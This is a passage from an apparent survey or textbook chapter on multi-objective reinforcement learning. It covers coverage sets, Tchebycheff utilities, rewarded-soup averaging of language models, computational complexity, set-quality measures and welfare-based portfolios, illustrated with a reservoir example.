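To find better policies, PCN picks an undominated return from its data, raises its value on one objective, and tries to reach the new target. The increase is at most one standard deviation of the undominated returns on that objective, which keeps the target close to returns the network was trained on. PCN also removes some data from crowded regions, because near-copies of a few policies would otherwise fill the dataset.

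In Deep Sea Treasure, PCN was the only one of three methods to find all ten policies on the front. It also had the highest hypervolume in the Minecart mining task and in a task of controlling traffic lights from images of a crossing. In a grid world with up to nine objectives, it generally had the highest hypervolume. With four or fewer objectives, however, another method matched or beat it on the worst-case gap, probably because PCN missed a few policies completely.

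Labels from single episodes could mislead the network when outcomes depend heavily on chance. Suppose a risky plan gives (9, 9) in half of all seasons and (1, 1) in the rest. Its average, (5, 5), is worse than C on both objectives, but after one lucky season the data contain (9, 9), which appears to dominate both B and C. A council that asked for (9, 9) would get the risky plan, which gives (1, 1) half the time. Engineers should run each policy many times and show the council the average, along with the spread if single seasons matter. The published version of PCN also handles only tasks with a fixed list of actions, which excludes most robots.

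### Giving every weighting a single target

A network that takes w as input can learn a clear rule only if each w has one right answer. With weighted sums, this condition fails at w = 4/9, where B, D and every mixture of the two tie. As w rises past 4/9, the right answer switches from D to B, which scores five points higher on water and four lower on safety. An engineer who sweeps through the weights gets only A, B and D, except that a tie may produce a mixture.

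In *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii replace the weighted sum with a smooth Tchebycheff utility:

u(f, w) = −τ log Σ exp(wᵢ(Iᵢ − fᵢ)/τ).

Here f is the value vector, I is the ideal point or a better one, and τ is a positive number that controls the smoothing. The exponential makes the largest weighted shortfall count most. As τ approaches zero, the score approaches the ordinary Tchebycheff score from the previous section, in which only the largest weighted shortfall counts. The table compares the ordinary Tchebycheff score with a weighted sum for a town that accepts mixtures, using I = (10, 9).

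| w | Best result for a weighted sum | Best result for the Tchebycheff function |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | D (3, 9) | (5.44, 7.05) |
| 0.44 | D (3, 9) | (6.47, 6.23) |
| 0.45 | B (8, 5) | (6.54, 6.17) |
| 0.60 | B (8, 5) | (7.57, 5.35) |
| 0.70 | A (10, 1) | (8.15, 4.69) |

Raising w from 0.44 to 0.45 replaces D with B under the weighted sum, but changes each score by less than a tenth of a point under the Tchebycheff function. The weights also mean something different under each function. At w = 0.7, the weighted sum gives more water but a flood safety score of 1, while the Tchebycheff function keeps safety near 5. A council that thinks of w as how much safety a unit of water is worth would misread the second column of results.

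Kubo and colleagues prove that each w has exactly one best value vector. Maximising u is the same as minimising

F(f) = Σ exp(wᵢ(Iᵢ − fᵢ)/τ).

If every weight is positive, each term curves upwards, so F is strictly convex, meaning that its value halfway between two different points is lower than the average of its values at those points. Only one attainable vector can therefore minimise F. The value vectors form a convex polytope, so the vector halfway between two minimisers would also be attainable and would have a lower F, which is impossible. The best vector is Pareto-optimal because improving one objective without worsening another lowers F. The paper also proves the converse, that every point on the front is best for some positive weights, so a fine enough sweep of the weights can get as close as the engineer likes to any point on the front.

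The best vector also varies continuously with the weights, provided that no weight falls below some minimum δ. Changing the weights changes the slope of F by at most U per unit, and F has curvature of at least μ, so the lowest point of F moves by at most U/μ per unit. But this limit can be too loose to help an engineer decide how finely to sweep the weights. For the reservoir with I = (11, 10), τ = 1 and δ = 0.1, it is about seven million points per unit of w, far more than the actual movement in the table.

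Kubo and colleagues find the best vector for a given w with an algorithm called Concave Mirror Descent Policy Iteration (CMDPI). In each round, it computes the policy's current value vector, calculates how much u would gain from a little more of each objective, and uses these gains as temporary weights for the next round of training. Suppose w is 0.5, τ is 1, I is (10, 9) and the current policy is B. B falls 2 points short of I on water and 4 on safety, so the temporary weights are 27% on water and 73% on safety. If training went all the way to D, the next weights would be 97% on water, and the policy might swing back and forth for ever. CMDPI prevents this by penalising large changes from the previous round's policy. After k rounds, the remaining loss of utility is at most a constant divided by k.

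An earlier method, CAPQL, also finds policies away from the corners of the front, by rewarding randomness in the agent's actions. But that reward lasts throughout training and can pull the final policy off the front. The penalty in CMDPI fades as the policy settles, so it does not change the target. In a test problem with four states, two actions and 100 weightings, weighted sums found only the corners of the front, CAPQL covered it with a bias, and CMDPI covered it more evenly.

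These proofs apply only to problems with finitely many states and actions, exact calculation and some chance of starting in every state, so they do not cover neural networks. The deep version has to estimate the point I from observed rewards, and the critic's predictions contain errors. Like the exact surfaces in the previous section, the guarantee also concerns only average outcomes under randomised policies, so it does not help the town that wants C.

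Kubo and colleagues tested the deep version on eight tasks with two to six objectives. They ran each method eight times per task, with two million steps of experience per run. PCSAC is their own simpler method with the same utility function, and PreCo is another recent preference-conditioned method. The table shows average ranks among the six methods, where 1 is best. Expected utility is the average benefit over many weightings.

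| Method | Hypervolume rank | Expected utility rank |
|---|---|---|
| CMDPI | 1.75 | 3.12 |
| PCSAC | 3.00 | 3.50 |
| PreCo | 3.75 | 3.38 |
| CAPQL | 4.12 | 3.50 |
| C-MORL | 4.12 | 3.62 |
| Weighted sum | 4.25 | 3.88 |

CMDPI consistently ranked near the top on hypervolume, coming first on three tasks, second on four and third on one. On expected utility, its lead was smaller than the margin of error, and it came last on a moon-landing task. These results give little reason to prefer CMDPI for users who weight the objectives differently from one another.

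C-MORL's low rank is also a reason to be cautious about rankings in general. It had the highest hypervolume on Minecart in its developers' own tests but scored zero there in these tests. The two groups used different training budgets and reference points, and such seemingly small choices can change the ranking. On eight robot tasks, Kubo and colleagues ran only PCSAC, because the full CMDPI update is hard to keep stable when actions are continuous. PCSAC tied for the best hypervolume rank among methods that don't learn a model of the environment and ranked first among those that do.

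### Averaging language models

A language model is also a policy, whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token (a word or part of a word). The rewards usually come from reward models, separate networks that predict how people would rate an answer, for example on helpfulness or factual accuracy. Training takes too much compute to produce a large population of models, such as one for each of the 92,378 possible weightings of ten objectives in steps of 0.1.

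Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, need only one training run per objective. They start from a single pre-trained model and fine-tune a separate copy on each reward. They then average the copies' parameters:

θ = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + … + λₙθₙ,

where θᵢ is the full list of parameters of copy i, and the λᵢ are shares that add up to 1. The engineer tries several sets of shares on test examples and keeps the one that the user's own reward ranks highest. None of this requires further training, and the result is one model of ordinary size that runs at ordinary cost.

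The shares λ, which are distinct from the weights w, describe a model's parameters. A model with λ = 0.5 is halfway between two copies in its parameters, but its behaviour need not be halfway between theirs. It also differs from a mixture policy, which follows one complete policy or the other. The method relies on two working hypotheses. The first is that, on every reward, the averaged model does at least as well as the average of the copies' scores. If the copies behaved like A and D, an even average could satisfy this hypothesis by matching an even mixture of the two. B dominates that mixture, so the first hypothesis alone would not make the averaged model worth having. The second hypothesis, which is much stronger, is that the averaged models form a Pareto coverage set.

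Rame and colleagues tested the method on LLaMA-7b, a language model with seven billion parameters. They fine-tuned it with low-rank adapters, small sets of added parameters that can change while the original ones stay fixed. For summaries, one reward model focused on completeness and the other on factual accuracy. They compared the averaged models, which required two training runs, with many models trained separately, each on a different weighting of the two rewards. Their version of hypervolume measures the area that a set fails to cover, so lower is better. The averaged models did nearly as well as the separately trained ones on news articles (0.367 versus 0.340) and slightly better on Reddit posts (1.176 versus 1.186).

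The method also worked on answers to technical questions, film reviews and a chat assistant with four reward models. The reward models in these tasks all measured whether an answer was adequate and differed mainly in how their developers had built them. They therefore conflict less than completeness and accuracy do, which makes these tasks weaker tests of a trade-off.

### What averaging can miss

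Averaging works best when fine-tuning keeps the copies close to their common starting point. Rame and colleagues prove that both hypotheses then hold approximately for simple quadratic rewards. The first hypothesis fails for networks trained from scratch, whose parameters can end up far apart.

An invented example with two parameters shows how averaging can miss a good compromise even when the first hypothesis holds. Suppose one copy ends up at (0, 0) and the other at (1, 1), and the rewards at any point (x, y) are

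R₁ = −(x² + 4y²) and R₂ = −(4(x − 1)² + (y − 1)²).

The even average of the parameters, (0.5, 0.5), scores −1.25 on both rewards, which is better than picking one copy by coin toss, which gives −2.5 on average. But the point (0.8, 0.2) scores −0.8 on both, and no average of the two copies can reach it, because every average has x = y. The first reward depends mainly on y and the second mainly on x, so the best compromise stays close to the first copy on y and close to the second on x. Averaging can't do this because it applies the same shares to both parameters.

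The engineer would not notice this by comparing the averaged models with one another, since they all lie on the same line. To check, she has to train at least one model directly on a weighted reward and see whether it beats the averages. Rame and colleagues ran this check with even weights in most of their language tasks, and with a full range of weights only for the summaries. An even-weight check can miss a failure near the ends of the range.

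Their guarantee for users is also limited to weighted sums. If the second hypothesis holds, each user whose reward is a weighted sum of the training rewards has an optimal set of shares. Someone who cares about a quality the reward models don't measure might still find an averaged model they like, but there is no theoretical guarantee that they will.

### Language models that take the weights as input

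Rame and colleagues average their models only after training, so training doesn't improve the averages. A preference-conditioned language model trains directly on many weightings. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes such models by where the preference weights enter the model. The RiC method puts them in the prompt. This is simple, but control may be limited, and the result can depend on how the numbers are written.

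Other methods feed the weights into the model's parameters. Panacea breaks an adapter down into components, each with its own strength, and sets some of these strengths from the weights. Wang and colleagues introduced conditional language policies in 2024, which feed the weights into the attention layers, where the model relates each token to the others. Vamplew and colleagues report that Wang's group demonstrated the approach on three desirable properties of summaries.

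*One Model for All* (2026) also aims for a single model that users can steer between objectives. *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (2026) trains the adapters together, whereas rewarded soups train each copy of the model separately and combine the copies later.

Some methods handle several objectives without letting the user set the trade-off. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) keeps a separate value estimate for each objective. At each step of writing, it shifts weight towards the objectives that are doing worst, and the model picks a continuation that does well under those weights while staying close to its usual style. This protects whichever objective is furthest behind, much as the town does when it judges a policy by its lower score. The rule is defensible, but it completes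 the ranking before the user has expressed a preference.

Even if users can adjust a model's preference weights, training can settle part of the trade-off beforehand. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes the standard goal as maximising the average weighted reward over a distribution of weights, so the engineer has to choose how often each weighting appears. Suppose 95% of the training weights are close to even and 5% put nearly everything on accuracy. One version of the model scores 7 for the common weightings and 4 for the rare ones, and another scores 6.8 and 6. Training favours the first because its average is higher, 6.85 against 6.76, although it scores two points lower for users who care mostly about accuracy and only 0.2 higher for everyone else. The paper's alternative is an adversarial distribution, which gives more training to the weightings on which the model performs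 badly.

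## What the set costs and how to tell whether it is good enough

A coverage set takes three kinds of work. People have to store, test and read its policies, a computer has to find them, and the agent has to gather the experience to learn them from, unless the engineer already has a model of the task. The three can grow at very different rates, so a task may need little experience and still have a Pareto front too large for anyone to read.

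### Counting policies and weightings

A deterministic stationary policy fixes one action for each state, so ten states with four actions each allow 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 policies. Other policies usually dominate most of these, but not always. In the task that Perny and colleagues constructed, all 1,024 combinations of ten decisions were on the Pareto front.

An engineer who trains one policy per weighting, with weights that vary in steps of 0.1, needs (n + 9)! / (10! (n − 1)!) policies, which is the number of ways to divide ten tenths among n objectives.

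| Objectives | Weightings in steps of 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 66 |
| 5 | 1,001 |
| 10 | 92,378 |
| 17 | 5,311,735 |

The last row is plausible. Hayes and colleagues cite a study in which buying a single tank involved about seventeen objectives. Even with ten, training for an hour per weighting would take more than ten years on one machine.

Most of those runs would probably be wasted. On the reservoir, the 11 weightings return D five times, B twice and A four times, so 11 runs produce three policies, and a finer grid would require more runs without finding any new ones.

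### What is hard to compute

How hard the set is to compute depends largely on whether the chooser accepts randomized policies. In *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Objectives*, Chatterjee, Majumdar and Henzinger (2006) studied both cases for discounted rewards and a fully known model. They started by asking whether any policy reaches a given target, such as 6.2 on both objectives.

If policies may randomise, a linear program answers this in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. The unknowns x(s,a) are the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. They can't be negative, and for every state s they must satisfy

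Σₐ x(s,a) = start(s) + γ Σ T(s|s′,a′) x(s′,a′),

where start(s) is 1 for the starting state and 0 for the others, and the second sum runs over all states s′ and actions a′. The agent then acts in each state exactly as often as it arrives there. Objective i earns Σ rᵢ(s,a) x(s,a), and the program requires this to be at least the target. With ten states and four actions, there are 40 unknowns instead of a million policies. Any solution gives a policy directly: in state s, take action a with probability x(s,a) divided by the sum of x(s,·).

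For deterministic stationary policies, the same question is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm exists only if P = NP. Chatterjee and colleagues prove this using a puzzle about choosing numbers that add up to a target. For example, an operator controls four releases, worth 3, 5, 6 and 9 points, and can use each for either water or flood safety. She can get 12 points for water and 11 for flood safety, or (12, 11), by putting 3 and 9 towards water. She can't reach (13, 10), because no selection of the four numbers adds up to 13. If she can randomise, she can also put the release worth 5 towards water with probability 0.2, which gives (13, 10) on average. The number of combinations grows from 16 for four releases to about 10³⁰ for a hundred. The puzzle is hard only when the numbers are large, because a table of reachable totals solves it quickly for small whole numbers.

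An approximate front with a proportional slack, like that of Perny and colleagues, is often enough. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (2000) proved in *On the Approximability of Trade-offs and Optimal Access of Web Sources* that such a front need not be large for multi-objective problems in general. They divide the space of scores into boxes whose upper edge is 1 + ε times the lower edge on every objective, and keep one solution from each box that contains a Pareto-optimal one. The set's size is polynomial in the problem size and in 1/ε, but exponential in the number of objectives.

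Finding that small set can still be hard. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis show that an efficient algorithm for it exists exactly when there is one for a "gap" problem. In the gap problem, the algorithm is given a target and must either return a solution that reaches it or report that no solution beats it by a factor of 1 + ε on every objective. With ε = 10% and the target (6, 4), the algorithm has to return a policy, because B reaches even (6.6, 4.4). For (7, 5), it may either return B or truthfully report that nothing reaches (7.7, 5.5). The gap problem is easier than the exact one because either answer is allowed in close cases.

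If the objectives are linear and any blend of two solutions is also a solution, an approximate front can be computed efficiently whenever the single-objective problem can be solved efficiently. Randomised policies meet this condition when the MDP is written as a linear program. Chatterjee and colleagues used this to show that, for discounted rewards, computing an approximate front takes time polynomial in the size of the MDP and in 1/ε, but exponential in the number of objectives. Without blending, there is no general rule. The front can be approximated efficiently for two-objective shortest paths, but not for two-objective minimum cuts (splitting a network in two by removing edges with the least total weight) unless P = NP.

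Researchers have since extended the result to other kinds of reward. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2008) covers objectives that are probabilities of reaching certain states. *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives* (2011) covers long-run averages, which Chatterjee and colleagues had left open. For long-run averages, computing the approximate front takes time exponential only in the number of objectives, while computing the exact front takes exponential time.

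Because of that exponent, a polynomial bound can still be very large. The simpler of Papadimitriou and Yannakakis's two algorithms first tries every combination of whole-number weights from 0 to 4k²/ε for k objectives, then tries larger weights. With ε = 10%, the first stage has about 26,000 combinations for two objectives and about 10³⁶ for ten.

### How much experience the agent needs

The need for experience can grow much more slowly. Suppose the engineer has a simulator in which she can try any action in any state. According to *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models*, the number of samples needed to serve every weighting of m known rewards to within ε grows as

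(SAH³/ε²) × min{S, log(em)},

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, e is about 2.718, and H = 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead still matter. The formula leaves out constants and some logarithmic factors. A matching lower bound shows that no method can do much better in the worst case.

The last factor measures how much leaving the weights open increases the data needed. It is 1 for a single reward, 1.7 for two objectives and 3.3 for ten, and it cannot exceed the number of states. Earlier bounds for this setting grew in proportion to m, so they required ten times as much data for ten objectives as for one. This bound grows more slowly because similar weightings have similar optimal values and can share most of their data.

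The formula shows how the number of samples needed grows, but it is no use for budgeting. With ten states, four actions, two objectives, γ = 0.9, scores between 0 and 10, an error of at most 1 and 95% confidence, the full bound, with the logarithmic factor written out, is about 170 trillion samples. The formula also does not include computation, and it applies only to weighted sums.

Outside a simulator, an agent can try an action in a state only after reaching that state. In *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the agent explores once, before anyone states a preference. It can then compute a randomised policy for any Tchebycheff weighting without exploring again. The number of exploration rounds grows as 1/ε², where ε is the error, so halving the error takes four times as many rounds.

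Practical algorithms can be far from these limits. *Variance Reduced Policy Gradient Method for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) estimates from experiments that the experience its method needs grows as about M⁴/ε³ for M objectives, so going from two objectives to four would take about 16 times as much. This is compatible with the earlier result, which applies to the best possible method for small problems with a simulator.

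Finding just one undominated option is much easier. *Are Stochastic Multi-objective Bandits Harder than Single-objective Bandits?* (2026) studies bandits, tasks in which the agent repeatedly picks from the same few options and learns how much reward each one gives. Its algorithm stops exploring once it has identified, with high confidence, an option that is best on some objective, and the difficulty can be of the same order as with a single reward. In the reservoir example, this would return A or D, the two most lopsided policies on the front.

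### Training times in practice

Measured computing time depends as much on the software as on the task. In the tests of C-MORL by Liu and colleagues, every method trained on 1.5 million steps of experience for continuous tasks with two objectives and 2.5 million for the one with nine. That increase is too small to explain why three methods ran out of time with nine objectives. One of them was PG-MORL, an evolutionary method that repeatedly searches for the best combination of policies to train next. If each round extends N policies, PG-MORL's computation grows as N^(n−2) for n objectives, while C-MORL's grows as nN. With six policies and nine objectives, the first expression is about 280,000 and the second is 54.

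*MO-Playground* (Janwani, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the delay to older methods running only a few simulations at a time on ordinary processors. Its algorithm runs thousands at once on a graphics processor. It trains a hypernetwork, a network that takes the weights on the objectives as input and outputs the parameters of a policy network. On standard robot tasks, it produced sets within minutes, 26 to 271 times faster than an earlier hypernetwork method. For a simulated humanoid with six objectives, including smoothness and energy efficiency, it took about two hours.

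By contrast, an earlier method called AMOR took five days on one graphics processor for seven objectives. That was a different problem, so comparing the two times doesn't give the speed-up. On tasks where both were tested, the new algorithm was up to 19 times faster. However, it trains on weighted sums, so the extra speed does not help it find C.

Training more policies does not always improve the set much. When Hu and Luo raised the number of policies they trained in parallel from six to ten, hypervolume on the two-legged walker rose by about 2%.

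### Four ways to score a set

Hypervolume, the most common measure, is the size of the region (an area when there are two objectives) between the policies and a reference point that is worse than all of them. For the reservoir, we can use (0, 0) as the reference point and add up the area in order of increasing water supply. D covers a rectangle of 3 × 9 = 27. C extends the region by 3 units of water at a height of 6, which adds 18. B adds 2 × 5 = 10 and A adds 2 × 1 = 2, for a total of 57. Without C, B's strip would be 5 units wide and the total would be 27 + 25 + 2 = 54. E adds nothing because it lies inside the region that B and C cover.

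An engineer can compute hypervolume without knowing the true front, and a set that dominates another always has a higher hypervolume. But hypervolume depends on the reference point. Moving the reference point to (0, −10) raises the area that only A covers from 2 to 22, while the areas that only B, C or D cover stay at 8, 3 and 9. A therefore goes from contributing the least hypervolume to contributing the most.

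Sparsity measures the gaps between the policies' scores. The engineer sorts the scores on each objective, squares the differences between neighbours, adds up the squares for all objectives and divides by the number of policies minus one. Lower sparsity is better. For A, B, C and D, the squares add up to 17 for water and 26 for safety, so sparsity is 43/3, or about 14.3.

The other two measures start from the chooser. Expected utility is the average, over a distribution of weightings, of the best score that the set offers:

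EU = E[max over v in the set of Σ wᵢvᵢ].

For a given utility function, utility loss is the score of the best available policy minus the score of the best policy in the set. The largest loss over a class of utility functions is the most that any user whose function is in that class can lose by choosing from the set.

Suppose the engineer offers only A and D. With weighted sums, B is the best policy when w is between 4/9 and 2/3, so only choosers in that range lose anything. Below w = 8/15, they pick D and lose (5 + 3w) − (9 − 6w) = 9w − 4, which rises with w. Above it, they pick A and lose (5 + 3w) − (1 + 9w) = 4 − 6w, which falls as w rises. The largest loss is therefore 0.8, at the corner weight w = 8/15, where A and D tie.

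The table compares four sets. Expected utility assumes every w from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The last column is for the town that judges by the lower of its two scores and does not accept mixtures.

| Set | Hypervolume | Sparsity | Expected utility | Largest loss for weighted sums | Loss for the town |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 57 | 14.3 | 7.72 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, D | 54 | 30.5 | 7.72 | 0 | 1 |
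| B, C | 46 | 5 | 6.67 | 3 | 0 |
| A, D | 34 | 113 | 7.63 | 0.8 | 3 |

Hypervolume ranks {B, C} well above {A, D}, but {A, D} is better for people who value outcomes by weighted sums. It gives them more on average and loses them far less in the worst case. Hypervolume also misranks the sets for the town. {A, B, D} has a hypervolume of 54 but leaves the town a point short of its best outcome, whereas C alone has a hypervolume of only 36 and would suit the town perfectly. Sparsity on its own is an even worse guide, because {B, C} has the lowest value in the table as a result of leaving out both ends of the front.

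Expected utility averages over weightings, so it can hide a loss that affects only some of them. Dropping B and C lowers expected utility by only about 1%, because most weightings lie outside the range where B is best. If the choosers are council members whose w lies between 0.5 and 0.6, their average loss is about 0.62, seven times the average over all weightings. Choosing the distribution therefore means deciding whose preferences count, as choosing the training weights for language models does.

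### How the scores mislead in published tests

The same discrepancies appear in experiments. On a simulated running robot, Hu and Luo's method and an older one called PFA were within 0.4% of each other on hypervolume, but PFA's sparsity was about 21 times as high. A user whose preferences fall in one of the gaps in PFA's set might get a poor match, despite the similar hypervolume.

Low sparsity, by contrast, can make a poor set look good. Liu and colleagues point out that a method that finds only a few similar policies will have small gaps between them. On a four-legged robot with three objectives, they found slightly lower sparsity for PG-MORL than for C-MORL, although PG-MORL had less than a quarter of C-MORL's hypervolume. In Minecart, C-MORL had the highest hypervolume and GPI-LS had the highest average expected utility, though the lead of GPI-LS was within the spread between runs.

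Hypervolume also exaggerates the differences between sets when there are many objectives. If one set falls 10% short of another on every objective, measured from the reference point, its hypervolume is 19% lower with two objectives and 61% lower with nine. On the nine-objective heating task, C-MORL's hypervolume was 9% higher than the next-best method's, which corresponds to roughly 1% per objective. Its expected utility was also about 1% higher.

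Even that second figure comes from a narrow test. For nine objectives, Liu and colleagues tested weights in steps of 0.5, which gives 45 weightings. Nine of them put all the weight on one objective, and the other 36 split it evenly between two. None represents someone who cares about three or more objectives, and such people are presumably the main reason to have nine.

Hypervolume is also slow to compute when there are many objectives. *Do We Really Need to Approach the Entire Pareto Front* (2026) times methods for Bayesian optimisation, in which an algorithm uses earlier results to pick each new design to test. One standard method picks the design with the largest expected gain in hypervolume. On an ordinary processor, each pick took about 4 seconds with three objectives, 36 seconds with five and 19 minutes with ten. A variant for noisy results took over three hours with ten.

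Largest utility loss is the most useful of the four measures for deciding when to stop, because it limits how much any chooser can lose, in the units of that chooser's own utility. It is also the hardest to compute, since it requires the best available policy for every utility function in the class. Linear support and IPRO provide limits on what is missing as they run. An engineer who uses neural networks has no such limit, but she can check the set as she would check averaged language models, by training a few policies directly at random weightings. If one of them beats everything in the set by 0.5, the largest loss is at least 0.5. If none does, that is some reassurance, but the set could still fall short at weightings she didn't test.

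### When retraining is cheaper

Sometimes the engineer should not compute a set. If a set takes as much computation as k single-policy runs, retraining on request takes less when there are fewer than k requests. On the reservoir problem, linear support takes five solves, so someone who expects to need three different values of w over the life of the dam would save two solves by solving for each value when it comes up.

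For robots, the comparison between training a whole set and retraining for each request has shifted quickly. Janwani and colleagues note that a single-reward walking policy for a four-legged robot trains within minutes on a graphics processor. If a run takes ten minutes, a set that takes two hours to train takes as long as retraining for 12 requests, and one that takes five days takes as long as retraining for 720. These robots and tasks differ, so the numbers are only a rough guide. For tasks where the whole set takes minutes, retraining saves almost no time.

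Without a coverage set, users may also have to wait for a new policy when their preferences change. Hayes and colleagues describe a commuter who wants a different balance between time and money than usual on the day of an important meeting. A conventional planner would have to start again for that trip, while a coverage set already includes an alternative. A dam operator who revises the weights w once a year, however, can easily wait for a training run.

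If policies are retrained on request, people who can't state w in advance have to go back to trial and error. Hayes and colleagues compare two studies of a wet clutch, in which a piston has to engage both quickly and smoothly. The first used a single reward and got acceptable results. The second tried several utility functions with different settings, and some of its policies were better than the first study's.

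A middle course is to gather the experience once and compute each policy only when someone asks for it. *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity* does this by solving an estimated model of the task for each requested w. The paper describes the result as an implicit approximate convex coverage set, because a near-optimal policy is available for every weighting even though the policies are never listed. This would suit an operator who learns the price of water each spring, but a council that wants to compare policies before committing to one still needs the list.

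## Showing people the options

A council can read four reservoir policies in a few minutes, but real sets are much larger. Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues (2023), in *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?*, estimate that a problem with five objectives can have hundreds of solutions, although most decision-makers want only one. Charts help up to a point. A parallel coordinates plot gives each objective a vertical axis and draws each policy as a line across all of them, but hundreds of lines are hard to tell apart. Scatter plots of each pair of objectives are easier to read, but four objectives need 6 plots and eleven need 55.

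Someone has to shorten the coverage set, show what the remaining policies do, and help people compare them. This work can settle part of the trade-off. The survey cites research suggesting that people often work out their preferences only when they face a choice, so how the options appear may affect what they decide they want.

### Shortening the list

One simple approach is to highlight policies that differ from one another. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025), which covers tasks such as hiring, produced more than 30 policies in each training run. Its charts highlight ten of them and show the others faintly. The ten are the best policy on each objective and a random selection of those that differ most from the rest. On the reservoir, this rule would always highlight the extremes, A and D. But according to the survey, the extreme solutions may not be the most suitable.

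Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, shorten the list with a guarantee. They start from one score per stakeholder and consider a whole family of welfare functions, the generalised p-means:

M(v) = ((v₁ᵖ + … + vₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p), for p from −∞ to 1.

The formula gives the ordinary average at p = 1, the geometric mean at p = 0, and the lowest score at p = −∞. The lower p is, the more the result depends on whoever is worst off. The table applies the formula to the reservoir, treating water supply and flood safety as two stakeholders.

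| Policy | Lowest score (p = −∞) | Geometric mean (p = 0) | Average (p = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| B | 5 | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| C | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| D | 3 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| E | 4 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

B is best when p is above about −2, and C is best below that. Kim and colleagues call a set of policies an α-approximate portfolio if, for every p in the range, it contains a policy that achieves at least a fraction α of the best possible score. With α = 0.9, C is enough on its own, because its worst result is 6 out of a possible 6.5, or 92%.

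Their algorithm finds a portfolio by going through the values of p in increasing order. With α = 0.95, it would work as follows on the reservoir.

1. It starts at p = −ln n / ln(1/α), which is about −13.5 for two stakeholders. Below this value, the p-mean is so close to the lowest score that one policy is good enough for the whole range down to −∞. The best policy at the starting point is C.
2. It checks whether C is good enough all the way up to p = 1. The best score there is 6.5, and 95% of that is 6.175. C scores only 6, so the algorithm has to look for a lower limit.
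3. It tries the midpoint, −6.3, and then −2.6. C is still the best policy at both, so the search moves up to −0.8. The best policy there is B, with 6.18. C's score of 6 is more than 95% of that, so C covers everything up to −0.8.
4. B takes over at −0.8. Its score of 6.18 is just above 6.175, so it covers the rest of the range. The portfolio is {B, C}.

The p-mean of fixed scores never falls as p rises, so checking the two ends of an interval is enough. If C's score at the lower end is at least 95% of the best score at the upper end, C reaches at least 95% of the best score at every point in between.

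The same fact limits the size of the portfolio. Except possibly at the last step, the algorithm moves to a new policy only after the best score has risen by a factor of at least 1/√α. In total, the best score can't rise by more than κ, the highest possible reward divided by the lowest. The portfolio therefore has at most about

2 ln κ / ln(1/α)

policies. For scores between 1 and 10 and a shortfall of 10%, this is about 45, however many stakeholders there are. The corresponding limit for an approximate Pareto front with ten objectives was nearly 100 trillion. The portfolio can be so much smaller because a single number, p, now has to describe everything the choosers might disagree about.

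Kim and colleagues tested the algorithm in three domains. In the first, an agency divides aid among twelve groups of neighbourhoods after a natural disaster. In the second, a taxi driver must divide time fairly among four routes. The third uses data from ARMMAN, an Indian charity that sends out weekly voice messages about maternal and child health. Its health workers can phone only some of the recipients each week, and a policy decides whom. The researchers used data on 2,100 recipients over 12 weeks and chose from 200 policies trained beforehand with different rewards. The table shows the lowest share of the best available score that each portfolio achieved at any value of p.

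| Domain | One policy | Two policies | Largest portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster aid | 0.706 | 0.904 | 1.000 (five policies) |
| Health calls | 0.924 | 0.982 | 1.000 (seven policies) |
| Taxi | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.99 (ten policies) |

For the health calls, two policies picked at random reached only 0.545 on average. The portfolio's 1.000 is relative to the best of the 200 policies, and there may be better ways to allocate the calls outside that set. The taxi results show that the guarantee depends on finding the best policy for each p. A portfolio of eight policies reached only 0.87, below the α of 0.9, which the researchers attributed to randomness in training.

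The algorithm can also take a lot of computation. It needed 69 lookups of the best policy for a given p to find the seven health policies. Those lookups are quick when they only compare 200 finished policies, but slow when each one requires a training run. A version that uses fewer lookups starts near the two ends of the range, then keeps splitting the interval that its portfolio seems to cover worst. It reached 0.990 with seven lookups.

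### What the shortening assumes

Kim and colleagues object that Pareto fronts give the chooser no guidance on how to weigh the trade-offs and provide no direct information about welfare. Their portfolio provides that guidance, but only by assuming that the right welfare function is a p-mean with p no higher than 1. This is a value judgement, and it removes policy D from the reservoir's list. For a resident with w = 0.2, D scores 7.8 and C scores 6.0, so removing D lowers the best score available to this resident by 1.8 points.

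They defend the family by noting that only its functions satisfy several standard axioms of welfare economics. One of these is symmetry, which means that swapping two stakeholders' scores makes no difference. Like Lorenz dominance, symmetry suits people with equal claims better than it suits water supply and flood safety, and it is debatable even for the health calls. Health workers often have to give some recipients priority, and the 200 policies came from rewards that gave such priority. For the portfolio, they then judge those policies by a standard under which no group counts for more than another.

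A council that accepts symmetry and wants to favour whoever is worst off loses nothing important by using such a portfolio. But the council should agree to those assumptions first, and the engineer should tell it that they have removed the safest policy on the Pareto front.

### Policies that score alike and act differently

Suppose training also finds a sixth policy, F, that scores (7.9, 5.1). Its scores are close to B's (8, 5), so an engineer shortening the list might keep either one. But B releases a little water every day, while F stores it for weeks and then opens the gates for two nights. The scores don't show this difference, which would matter to anyone who camps on the river bank.

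Mone and colleagues adapted Deep Sea Treasure into a small test of this problem. Their Left-Right version keeps the two usual objectives, treasure value and time, but puts treasures on both sides of the starting point, so neighbouring policies on the Pareto front can travel in opposite directions. In a control version, Smooth Deep Sea Treasure, the treasures lie along a single descending curve.

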